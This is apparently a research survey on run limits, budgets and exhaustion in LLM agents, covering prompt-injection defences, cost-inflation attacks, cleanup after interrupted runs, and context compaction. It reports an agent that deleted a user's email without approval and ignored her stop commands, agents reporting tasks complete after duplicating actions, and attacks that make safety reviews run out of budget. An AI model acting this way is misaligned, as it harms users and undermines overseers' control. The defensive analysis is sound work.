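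According to Schneider, a monitor still can't enforce this rule if the waiting time is in seconds, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. If the waiting time is a number of execution steps, the monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the program at the limit, because a stopped program takes no more steps. But the user then has no more access to the resource than before.

Basin and colleagues explain the difference by separating actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. But it can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because if time runs out without a delivery, it can only record the violation.

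For an agent, "no new model call after ten minutes" resembles the login ban, and a runtime can enforce it. "The user has an answer within ten minutes" resembles the delivery rule. Spending is similar because once a call has gone to the provider, the runtime can only observe its cost, so a strict spending cap needs reservations.

Monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some liveness properties. For example, an agent runtime could insert a standard reply when a run reaches its limit, so that the user always gets some answer. But the runtime can't insert a correct summary of emails that the agent never finished reading.

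### How good the reasons for separation are

A cap on steps is a safety property, like any ban on an action, so a difference in kind doesn't explain why run limits are kept apart from permission rules. It would explain keeping a promise to finish the task apart, since that is a different kind of property. Costa and colleagues say that their loop could easily record the actions so far and check any condition on that record. A limit of 20 tool calls would be such a condition. Their method could therefore enforce a count, but they chose to develop policies that look only at the planner's latest action.

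Labels don't record quantity, so any limit on quantity needs a separate counter. Combining untrusted data with more untrusted data gives the label "untrusted" again, so an agent that has read a thousand emails from strangers has the same integrity label as an agent that has read one. FIDES also labels data by type, such as a yes-or-no answer or free text, to limit how much untrusted information gets through. But two yes-or-no answers together still have the yes-or-no type. Over a thousand rounds, such answers could in principle carry a thousand bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of plain text, under a label meant for a single bit.

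Untrusted data should also be able to affect how much work an agent does. A customer who sends a 40-page complaint causes more work than one who sends a single line, and a support agent should read both. In 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks, the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent finds. A rule that kept untrusted data from affecting the length of a run would make many of these tasks impossible.

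An operator can decide in principle that a stranger must never cause a bank transfer, but no similar principle determines how many pages a stranger may cause an agent to read, because that depends on the budget and the value of the task. This is probably the strongest argument for separate controls.

Another argument is that stopping a run protects integrity but harms availability. On AgentDojo, policy checks reduced the share of office tasks that the basic agent completed from 75% to 37%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20%. FIDES's completion rate fell much less, from 63.5% to 59% on office tasks and from 63.8% to 47.6% on Slack tasks, because hiding untrusted data keeps more of the agent's requests trusted.

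Policy checks can give an outsider a new way to block a task. In the basic agent, any untrusted email in the context prevents later consequential actions, even if the email contains no instructions, so a stranger can block them just by emailing the user. Under attack, the basic agent completed 67.6% of the Slack tasks without policy checks and 9.5% with them. FIDES completed 44.7% without the checks and 41.9% with them.

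When the runtime blocked a call in these tests, it reported the violation to the agent and let the run continue so that the agent could try something else. This saves some tasks but uses another model call for every attempt. An agent that keeps requesting a forbidden action could therefore continue until it reaches a run limit. The conflict between stopping a run and providing service is a weak argument for separating permission rules from caps, since a cap also protects one party by ending another party's service.

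Designers can also point to the quotas that operating systems, gateways and model providers already have, so a paper on information flow doesn't need to add another. Researchers may leave exhaustion aside for this reason, but these lower-layer quotas can't replace a limit on each run.

Finally, separate rules keep the proofs smaller. Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality guarantee called explicit secrecy, which covers the data that flows along a given path through the run but not which path the agent takes. A guarantee that also covered the choice of path would forbid too many useful tool calls. The proof therefore doesn't cover the number of passes through the loop.

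A combined proof of integrity and a spending guarantee would depend on correct labels and on the assumptions behind the spending guarantee, such as the provider reporting usage honestly. Schneider recommends building a security policy from simple parts that different components can enforce, partly because each component then has to be trusted only for its own part. Monitors that run side by side enforce all their safety properties, so separating them doesn't weaken enforcement.

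An integrity policy and a call cap can each leave an agent able to complete a task but together prevent it. Suppose an agent can finish a job in 15 calls with a tool that the integrity policy forbids, or in 25 calls without it. The agent can take the short route if the only control is a cap of 20 calls, and the long route if the only control is the integrity policy, but it fails if both apply. Operators can build and verify the controls separately, but they have to choose the settings together.

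### The case for a common framework

Security researchers have long argued that designers can specify and check protection against denial of service, much as they do for confidentiality and integrity. Gligor's maximum waiting time gave designers a requirement precise enough to test. In 1992, Jonathan Millen proposed a model in which a trusted component allocates resources such as processor time, so designers can check whether every process gets what it needs within a finite or fixed time. Myers, in *Programming with Explicit Security Policies*, says a trustworthy system must protect availability from end to end, along with confidentiality and integrity.

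*End-to-End Availability Policies and Noninterference* (Zheng and Myers, 2005) extends labels for confidentiality and integrity, much like those in FIDES, to cover availability as well. The resulting guarantee is a form of noninterference, which roughly requires that what an attacker controls makes no difference to what the policy protects. For availability, this means that the attacker can't affect whether a result arrives.

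If an untrusted value decides when a loop ends, whoever supplies that value also decides whether anything after the loop runs. In the mailbox example, the stranger controls the answer to "is the status clear?" and therefore whether the summary is delivered. A label system that covers availability could flag this dependence, but the two rules in FIDES permit it.

Zheng and Myers write their requirements as annotations in a small programming language and check them before the program runs. Because this kind of analysis considers all possible runs of a program, Schneider's result about monitors doesn't apply to it. But the analysis requires a complete program in advance, which an agent that chooses each step as it goes doesn't have, so the approach fits plan-then-execute designs best. It would probably also reject the honest version of the mailbox task, in which the emails are supposed to determine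 how long the agent reads.

seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its correctness, is an example from practice. A program in seL4 needs a capability for everything it uses, which is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and the operations the holder may perform on it. Memory worked this way from the beginning, but processor time didn't. A program with the highest priority could keep the processor to itself, even if it had no permission to touch anyone else's data.

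The developers later made processor time subject to capabilities too. Each new capability has a budget and a period, such as 2 milliseconds in every 10. A program with that capability gets at most a fifth of the processor's time, and once it uses up its budget, it has to wait for the next period. One mechanism now controls both whether a program may run and for how long. But the kernel doesn't check whether the budgets add up to more than the available time, so the system's designer still has to.

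An agent runtime could do the same by attaching a usage limit to each permission, for example "may search the mailbox, at most 15 times". *Bounded Autonomy* comes close by giving each subtask both a set of allowed tools and a token budget.

Labels could also make a run limit more selective. Suppose a run may make 40 model calls, but only ten after untrusted data enters the planning model's context. The mailbox loop would end ten calls after an answer first entered that context, while a long task on trusted data could use all 40. The rule would need only a counter and the label that FIDES already keeps, and it fits the extension that Costa and colleagues describe.

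The ten-call limit would stop some honest tasks that use outside data and need more calls. An attacker could still waste ten calls per run, and loops over trusted data would still need the total cap. One monitor can hold both labels and budgets, so the opposing case is convincing about the mechanism. But someone would still have to choose the numbers, because they can't be derived from the labels.

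### How common the separation is

The survey by Wang and colleagues, in which none of 41 defences protected availability, offers a partial explanation. All the defences share the aim of keeping the agent's actions in line with what the user intended, and none of them keeps track of costs. Of the 16 defences that control an agent's actions while it runs, 15 protect both integrity and confidentiality. FIDES is among them, along with four other well-known systems:

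- Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use.
- Prompt Flow Integrity, or PFI, keeps untrusted data away from the part of the agent that plans.
- ACE also bases its plans only on trusted instructions.
- IsolateGPT runs parts of an agent in separate environments so that one can't attack another.

The classification records what each defence protects, but it doesn't show that the designers deliberately excluded exhaustion. The designers of FIDES name higher costs as a possible aim of an attacker. Researchers sometimes state exclusions outright. Costa and colleagues exclude leaks through timing and the length of network packets from their model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the designers of CaMeL, which separates task planning from untrusted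 data, excluded attacks that only produce misleading text.

Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe list the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of data as the assets to protect, and describe this as the standard threat model in the field. Their comparison of seven defences has columns for integrity, confidentiality and reported cost, but none for availability. The cost column shows that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an agent without it.

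In their own test of Progent, the increase was larger. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% but needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Progent uses a model to write and update its rules, which in this test was the same small model. At that ratio, a task that normally takes four calls would take 60, so a cap of 20 that suited the unprotected agent would stop the protected one long before it finished. The test has not been peer reviewed and covered only eight user tasks in each of three environments.

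The researchers left out AgentDojo's travel environment because the small model fell into extremely long loops there, which made the tests too expensive to run. Uncontrolled consumption therefore changed the design of a security experiment, but it doesn't appear in the experiment's results on attacks.

Industry guidance also lists the problems separately. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. In the 2026 edition, prompt injection is first and "unbounded consumption" is sixth, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. Unbounded consumption was tenth in 2025. OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs needed to deal with the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

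The new rank doesn't measure how often agents run out of control, because the category also includes attempts to copy a model by sending it huge numbers of queries. But OWASP does describe how a long session can become expensive without triggering a rate limit. In its example, the cost of a turn climbs from about $0.001 at the start to $0.50 by turn 100. If the increase were steady, the 100 turns would cost about $25.

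Prompt injection and unbounded consumption can overlap, although OWASP lists them separately. In one of OWASP's scenarios for unbounded consumption, a poisoned source keeps giving an agent more topics to investigate, so untrusted text drives the agent's actions as it does in a prompt injection. The security company Forcepoint simulated this attack on a research assistant. SC Media reports that the assistant made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10 when it had no limits, and one call for $0.02 when it had a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic cut-off.

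Forcepoint chose both the maximum of 500 calls and the price per call, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of real losses. The company also said it had not yet seen this attack outside a simulation. A research assistant that stops after one call probably can't do much research.

Jyotika Singh, who ran the simulation, considers the division of responsibilities a harder problem than the technical design. She points out that security teams rarely look at cloud bills and finance departments rarely review how an agent works. The searches security teams run for injections and stolen data also leave out spending figures. In a company organised this way, an agent that rereads a mailbox all night may set off no security alarm and go unnoticed until someone checks the invoice.

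## What happens when a run reaches its limit

A run limit would end the mailbox loop before morning, but the manager would still have no summary. What the runtime does next affects whether the user gets anything for the money already spent and whether the agent's half-finished changes do harm.

### Five ways to respond

| Response | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an error | The budget, and the user from mistaking an unfinished task for a finished one | The work so far, unless the runtime saves it |
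| Force a final answer | Some value from the work so far | Reliability, and the cost of one more model call |
| Ask a person | Valuable tasks that need a larger budget | Time and someone's attention |
| Switch to a cheaper model | Continuity of service | Quality, and the cap itself if the cheaper model has none |
| Save the state and resume later | The work so far and the chance to finish | A firm total, unless the count continues after the restart |

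When a run reaches its limit, OpenAI's and Anthropic's kits both report an error by default. An error can also affect only one part of a run. In *AgentSys* (2026), a design against prompt injection, worker agents read untrusted tool results. When a check rejects a worker's tool call, a model removes any text that looks like an instruction from the tool result, and the worker tries again. Once the worker uses up its small budget of attempts, it returns a preset error to the agent that started it, and that agent can continue the task.

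To force a final answer, the runtime calls the model one last time, without tools, and prompts it for its best answer so far. This call comes when the context is longest. In the 100-call run from the cost formula, the model would read about 100,000 tokens in this call, so the runtime has to reserve that many.

A run's latest answer isn't always its best. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly, and on a medical benchmark the models replaced good answers with worse ones. The search agent in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping every answer it has checked. When the budget runs out, a model picks the best of them.

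An agent's final answer can also leave out damage done during the run. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services, such as billing and email, where some requests timed out or failed. In 90% of the episodes where an agent carried out an action twice, it reported the task as completed. A runtime that forces an answer should therefore add its own list of the actions that succeeded and a note that the limit cut the run short.

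Asking a person suits tasks where a wrong action could do serious harm. *RegenHarness* (2026), a control system for robots, requires escalation or termination once the recovery budget is used up, and doesn't allow another automatic attempt. If the robot's next action is unsafe, the system brings the robot to a safe stop before handing over to a human. An office agent that asks for more budget at night may wait until morning for an answer, so the runtime also needs a rule for when nobody responds.

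Switching to a cheaper model makes the remaining money last longer, but it doesn't end a loop. At a tenth of the price, a loop that cost $4 an hour costs 40 cents an hour and may run unnoticed for longer. Saving the state doesn't end a loop either if the count restarts when the run resumes, as the dollar count does in Anthropic's kit.

Operators can combine these responses in a fixed order. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) surveys 70 agent systems and reports that those built on a simple loop commonly had no formal limit on recovery attempts. Some agents repeated a failing approach endlessly, while others abandoned a good plan after a temporary error. The paper proposes requiring the agent to try repairs that use fewer resources before it may replan. This makes resource use predictable, but an agent that immediately detects a hopeless plan must still try those repairs first.

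### Forty records and 57 steps

Suppose an agent has to move 40 customer records from an old database to a new one. It has no tool for moving a record, so it copies each one and then deletes the original, which takes 80 steps. A limit stops it after step 57, which copies record 29. By then, 28 records have moved, record 29 is in both databases, and 11 records are untouched.

The user now runs the task again. The result depends on how the new run begins, assuming that the new database accepts duplicates.

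| Start of the new run | Old database at the end | New database at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the old database and moves what it finds | Empty | 41 records, with record 29 twice |
| Empties the new database to start afresh, then moves what is left | Empty | 12 records; the other 28 are lost |
| Compares the databases, deletes the original of record 29 and continues | Empty | 40 records |

A run that follows the original list of 40 records fails immediately because the original of record 1 is gone. An agent might then try to fix the problem by emptying the new database, which would destroy the only copies of 28 records.

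Automatic restarts can multiply the duplicates. With a limit of 11 steps, each run moves five records and copies a sixth. If the next run lists the old database, it copies that sixth record again. The job finishes in the eighth run, with 47 records in the new database.

Real agents make mistakes of this kind. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recordings of agents that write code to operate simulated apps, mostly for shopping. They looked for blocks of code that failed after some of their changes had taken effect. In 30 of the 143 such cases with a clear outcome, what the agent did next caused harm. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

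Of the 30 harmful continuations, 20 repeated an effect, such as placing an order again. Four deleted existing data, including shopping carts that users had filled before the run, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A monitor that checked for repeated calls would have caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm in the wider sample.

These agents failed because of errors in their code and still had their history. A new run after a limit may start without that history, so it could do worse. But most of the recordings came from older models, and some of the wrong orders may have been planning errors unrelated to the interruption.

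### Safe points and repeatable tools

The simplest remedy is to stop only between records. The runtime treats each copy and its deletion as a unit, which it starts only if two steps remain. With a limit of 57, it stops after step 56, with 28 records moved and 12 untouched. A new run can then list the records left in the old database and continue safely.

This wastes one step here, but a unit of 20 steps could leave 19 unused, and a unit larger than the cap could never start. Someone also has to declare which calls belong together. A single tool that moves a record would avoid the problem if the database carried out both halves of the move as one transaction. The whole job would then take 40 steps and fit within the limit.

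A time limit is harder to handle, because a request may still take effect after the runtime stops waiting for it. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe if there is evidence that the action didn't happen, if repeating the action has no further effect, or if the service recognises duplicates.

An agent sometimes can't get evidence that an action didn't happen. Li proves this by comparing a request that never arrived with one that is still on its way. In both cases, the agent sees a timeout and then no sign of the change until the delayed request arrives. An agent that always finishes the task when a request is lost has to resend it, so it will also resend a delayed request and produce a duplicate if the original arrives late enough. Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

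The experiments match the proof. The strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when checking the service could reveal what had happened, and in 56% when the request was still in flight.

The remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with a request. If the service has already handled a request with that key, it returns the earlier result and changes nothing. When Li let every service accept keys, the agents used them in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the episodes that still had duplicates, the agent had left the key out of its first request or changed it for the retry.

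Trofimov and Novikov found keys much less helpful in a small pilot with 17 episodes and one open model. Six continuations did harm without keys, and five did with them. The model had to rewrite whole blocks of code, and it gave the same operation a new key each time. Both results point to the same cause of failure, but it occurred at different rates, probably because repeating one request is easier than recognising it inside rewritten code.

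A runtime could build the key itself from the call's content. In 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful continuations, this would have caught every harmful action. But it would also have matched legitimate repetitions in 30 episodes, such as adding a product again after emptying the cart. For the 40 records, a key made from the job number, the record number and the action would avoid these false matches. The database still has to support keys, and the runtime has to store the job number where a restart can't erase it.

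### Undoing what the run has done

If an agent can't finish, it may be able to undo its work. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed this idea for database operations that take hours or days. Locking all the data for that long would block everyone else. They therefore split a long operation into short transactions T₁ to Tₙ, and give each a compensating transaction C that reverses its effect. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

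T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

A run can complete, or it can stop after transaction j, in which case the system reverses the completed transactions from last to first.

Compensation changes the current data rather than restoring an old copy. If a saga reserves a seat on a flight and later cancels it, the compensating transaction subtracts one from the current number of reservations. Restoring the old number would erase bookings that other customers had made in between. Those customers may also have seen the seat as taken before the system reversed the saga.

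For the 40 records, deleting the copy compensates for copying a record, and copying the record back compensates for deleting it. If the run stops after step 57, reversing everything takes 57 steps, while finishing takes 23. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allow save-points, so a saga can be partly reversed and then continue from one of them. With a save-point after each record, the runtime only has to delete the new copy of record 29 to return to the last save-point.

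*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of LLM agents. It logs each operation, the action that would reverse it, and which later operations depend on it. If a flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and train bookings that depend on the flight but can leave unrelated ones alone. As in the original sagas, others can see intermediate results.

Someone has to write a reversing action for every operation, and some operations can't be reversed. An agent can send a correction after a wrong email, but it can't make the recipient forget the first one. Similarly, Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice for a while. Trofimov and Novikov point out that compensation also requires a reliable record of which changes took effect. Without one, an agent has to guess and may delete something that existed before the run.

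### A budget held back for cleanup

Cleanup uses resources too, and a run that has spent its whole budget can't pay for it. The runtime can prevent this by checking one condition before every step:

amount spent + largest cost of the next step + largest cost of cleaning up after it ≤ cap

If the agent only has to reach the end of the current record, the reserve is small. If the runtime had held back one extra step in the example, the agent could have deleted the original of record 29 after step 57. A second extra step would have let it check the new copy first.

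Keeping the option of undoing everything requires a much higher step limit. Undoing 79 steps takes another 79, so an 80-step job needs a limit of 158. With a limit of 80, the runtime would have to start undoing its work after 40 steps.

The resources needed for cleanup are easiest to predict if ordinary software does it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing the compensating programs in the database in advance so that a crash can't destroy them. An agent runtime can do the same. If a model has to work out how to clean up, it may make many calls and still fail.

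*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) counts failed recovery attempts against the budget because they have already used time and money. Recovery often failed in the experiments on *Bounded Autonomy*. Chen and colleagues report that it completed 81% of the interrupted subtasks it accepted under the attack with oversized results and 59% under the attack with false timeouts.

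Like the recovery pool in *Bounded Autonomy*, the reserve must not refill when a run restarts. If every interruption brought a new reserve of 50,000 tokens, an attacker who caused 20 interruptions could stretch a run with 450,000 tokens for ordinary work to 1.45 million. The runtime therefore has to store the remaining reserve with the task, outside the process that restarts. An operator can still grant more after reviewing the case, but a scheduler that restarts failed jobs shouldn't be able to.

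A large reserve also leaves less for the task. *From Trace to Fix* (2026) counts further checks and repairs against the same budget so that a planner can compare them. A model forecasts what each option would achieve, so the comparison depends on how accurate those forecasts are. Ordinary software rejects any option that would exceed the budget.

### What an attacker can do within the cap

A cap that works perfectly can give an attacker an easy way to stop a task. A hostile document might make an uncapped run use ten times the resources but still end in a correct answer, whereas under a cap the same document can use up the budget and cause a refusal. This probably explains part of the fall in task success under Chen and colleagues' strongest context attack. In *AgentSys*, a tool result that keeps failing the check uses up the worker's attempts, and that subtask ends in an error.

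If a company's support agent has a shared budget of $100 a day and a limit of $0.50 per run, 200 runs that reach the limit can shut down the service for everyone until the next day. Giving each customer a separate allowance helps, as long as an attacker can't easily open new accounts. The company could also reserve part of the daily budget for customers it already knows.

An attacker can also exploit a cap on the number of items a run processes. Suppose an agent summarises at most 100 unread messages, newest first, and a mailbox has 50 genuine ones. Someone who then sends 100 junk messages pushes every genuine message out of the summary. The run ends normally and within budget, so the user may not notice. If the agent chose 100 of the 150 messages at random, it would read about 33 genuine ones on average.

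A limit of five messages per sender would stop an attacker with a single address but not one with 20. The runtime should at least report that it left out 50 of 150 messages. Integrity rules wouldn't catch this attack, because it works even if the agent follows no instruction in the junk messages.

An attacker may also keep many runs just below the cap. If a normal run costs 5 cents and the cap is $1, a run inflated to 90 cents doesn't trigger it. If this happens to 1,000 runs a day, the daily bill for them rises from $50 to $900. A $5 cap would not have stopped any of the attack sessions that Zhang and colleagues priced. To find such an attack, an operator has to add up spending by customer, tool and data source, and compare it with earlier weeks.

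### How large the limit should be

A tight cap limits how much an attacker can waste per run, but it also stops legitimate tasks that need more. McFadyen and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the effect of larger budgets by giving six models far more tokens than published tests normally allow and recording when each first reached its best result.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
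|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

If half the runs are still unsolved at the usual budget and all of those use the full extension, each additional success takes about 39 million tokens on FrontierMath and 2.6 billion on SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The study also counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the last one was wrong, which favors long runs.

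A small cap can still be too low for software tasks, even though going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added almost nothing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%, so a cap of 1 million would have stopped many solvable tasks.

A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that would take a person ten times as long needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied a lot. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Models completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

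In earlier tests on cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 10 million to 20 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but took ten times as many extra tokens. Such a curve has no natural stopping point, so the operator has to decide how much another completed task is worth.

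One cap for every task will be too tight for some and too loose for others. An operator can set separate caps for short and long kinds of work, based on honest runs, and require a person's approval to exceed them. If software can check the milestones, another option is to raise the cap only after verified progress, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

### Agents that know their remaining budget

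A larger cap helps only if the agent uses it. Liu and colleagues gave web-search agents a budget of 100 calls for each tool, but an agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only about 14 searches per question because it stopped when it judged that it had an answer or was stuck.

The researchers then added a short message after each tool result, showing how many calls the agent had used and how many remained. With 100 calls per tool, the message raised accuracy on a hard search benchmark from 12.6% to 14.6%. With the message and only 10 calls, accuracy was 12.8%, about the same as with 100 calls and no message, and each question cost 6.8 cents instead of 9.9. The message helped agents use their allowance better, but it didn't always save money. At the same cap of 10 calls, it raised the cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents.

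Agents are poor at estimating how many more resources they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded runs at each turn and asked the same model to predict how much more it would need or declare the task impossible. They tested five models on puzzles, web search, software repair and warehouse management. Underestimates were more common than overestimates in every combination of model and task.

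Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The runtime still needs a hard cap, because models often missed failures and a hostile tool result could influence their predictions. In failed runs, the warning typically came only in the last fifth of the run, which is late for saving money but may leave the agent enough budget to finish moving its current record.

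## How exhaustion can damage integrity and confidentiality

Running out of budget can harm more than availability, because a run that stops at its limit can leave duplicate orders or half-moved records. Exhaustion can also disable a security check or push an instruction out of the context, and the timing of the stop can reveal a secret.

### Checks that run out of time

Web browsers had this problem long before agents did. When a browser connects to a secure site, it receives a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. If someone steals the key, the issuer has to revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to contact the issuer during each connection to check whether the certificate had been revoked.

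When the issuer didn't answer, browsers accepted the certificate anyway (they "failed open"), according to ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a Chrome developer. Failing closed would have locked people out of hotel Wi-Fi, where the login page often needs a certificate but the network blocks all other traffic, including the revocation check, until the user logs in.

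ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) points out that failing closed would also have let anyone who overloaded an issuer's server take down many of the websites that relied on it.

But failing open made the check nearly useless. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the user's traffic, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the query to the issuer too. The 2012 post compares the check to a seat belt that may work 99% of the time but snaps in a crash.

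Agent runtimes face the same choice when a second model reviews each action before it runs, because the review also uses time and tokens. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when the review hits its token limit, the runtime either lets the action pass unreviewed or denies service to legitimate users.

Failing closed is more likely to disrupt long runs. If each review fails by chance 1% of the time, a run with 50 actions has a 39% chance of at least one failed review. Repeating each failed review once lowers this to about 0.5%. A retry does little against an attacker, who can make the second review fail for the same reason as the first.

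A check that fails open still has some value if the attacker can't affect it. The 2014 post gives the example of a signed program sent by email, where the sender usually can't block the recipient's connection to the issuer. The author of a malicious email can't block an agent's connections either, but a reviewing model may have to read the email, so the author can influence how long the review takes. A program that compares a recipient's address with a list takes almost no time, whatever the email contains. FIDES's label checks are of this kind.

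Browser makers eventually stopped relying on live revocation checks. Chrome began sending users a list of important revocations, so an attacker would have to block every update from the moment of revocation instead of a single check during the attack. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, Firefox has stored revocation data on the user's computer since version 137 and updates it every 12 hours. Aas (2025) announced in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt had switched off its live checking service, mainly to protect users' privacy.

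An agent runtime can keep its permission rules on the same machine and apply them with ordinary software. Where it needs a model's judgement, it can set aside a token budget for reviews, so a long task can't use up the tokens meant for checking it. If a review still fails, the runtime could allow a harmless read but block a payment.

### Instructions lost when the context is shortened

When a long run fills the context, many runtimes replace older history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that whatever compaction leaves out no longer reaches the model. This can include an instruction to ask before acting, as well as old search results.

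In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she said she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. This worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process. The agent carried on while she told it to stop three times in three minutes.

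Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored new commands to stop. Yue wasn't sure of the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete emails.

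Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an inbox and a similar instruction to an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the runtime compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so after compaction in 30 of them.

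The instruction survived compaction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of these (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore probably caused most of the deletions, but keeping it in the context didn't always prevent them.

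The researchers then inserted 15 different instructions into long chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks. On average, the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions, but results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting. Many of the long histories were separate sessions on similar topics joined together, which may make an instruction from the first session look less relevant than it would in a single task. But even with 126 real instructions from software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

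Compacting earlier may help. With 10,000 tokens of history instead of 100,000, retention reached about 90% in the tool-use sessions, though a long run would then need compaction more often. Users can also mark an instruction as important, which raised retention with one compaction method, but only from 9.1% to 22%.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents broke company rules after compaction. Chen gave seven models nine tasks, each with a rule and a later request that would break it. With the rule still in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of cases. When they were given no rule, they took the same action in 47% of cases, so compaction removed much of the rules' effect.

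After compaction, the models mostly continued to obey rules that matched their training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, but they were much more likely to break rules specific to one company. Violations of one such rule, a ban on purchases above $100, rose from zero to 43%. A spending limit that exists only as an instruction can therefore disappear during a long run, when the bill is also likely to be high.

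How much a rule suffered depended on where the runtime kept it. Chen tested this with three models and five of the company rules.

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message, which the runtime preserved | 0 percentage points |
| Instruction from the user | 50 percentage points |
| Stored memory | 45 percentage points |
| Tool output | 33 percentage points |

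Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and longer ones did less harm. When the limit on a summary's length fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. An operator who shortens the history more to save tokens therefore runs a greater risk of losing the rules stored in it.

Both papers propose keeping instructions out of the summary. Chen's runtime saves the rules separately and restores them after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main tests. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect instructions from the user's messages as they arrived. This method kept more than 90% of the instructions. Models then chose the option that followed the instruction in 93% to 96% of tests, up from about 54%, which is only slightly better than guessing between the two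 options in each test.

A saved instruction still works only if the model follows it. The runtime can enforce Yue's instruction more reliably by refusing every deletion until she gives approval through a separate button. The rule is then part of ordinary software, so a full context can't erase it.

### Leaks through the end of a run

Suppose a confidential file records whether a company plans a merger. An agent may read the file but may not reveal its contents to outsiders. If a merger is planned, the agent's program makes the agent reread the file forever. If not, the agent sends a supplier its usual message, "Daily check complete".

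The message contains nothing secret, but it arrives if and only if there is no merger, so a supplier who knows the program can learn whether there is one. This narrows two possibilities to one, so the run has leaked one bit of information.

A run limit doesn't close this leak. If the runtime stops the loop after ten minutes, the supplier still receives no message. A known limit even makes the leak easier to use, because the supplier knows how long to wait before drawing a conclusion.

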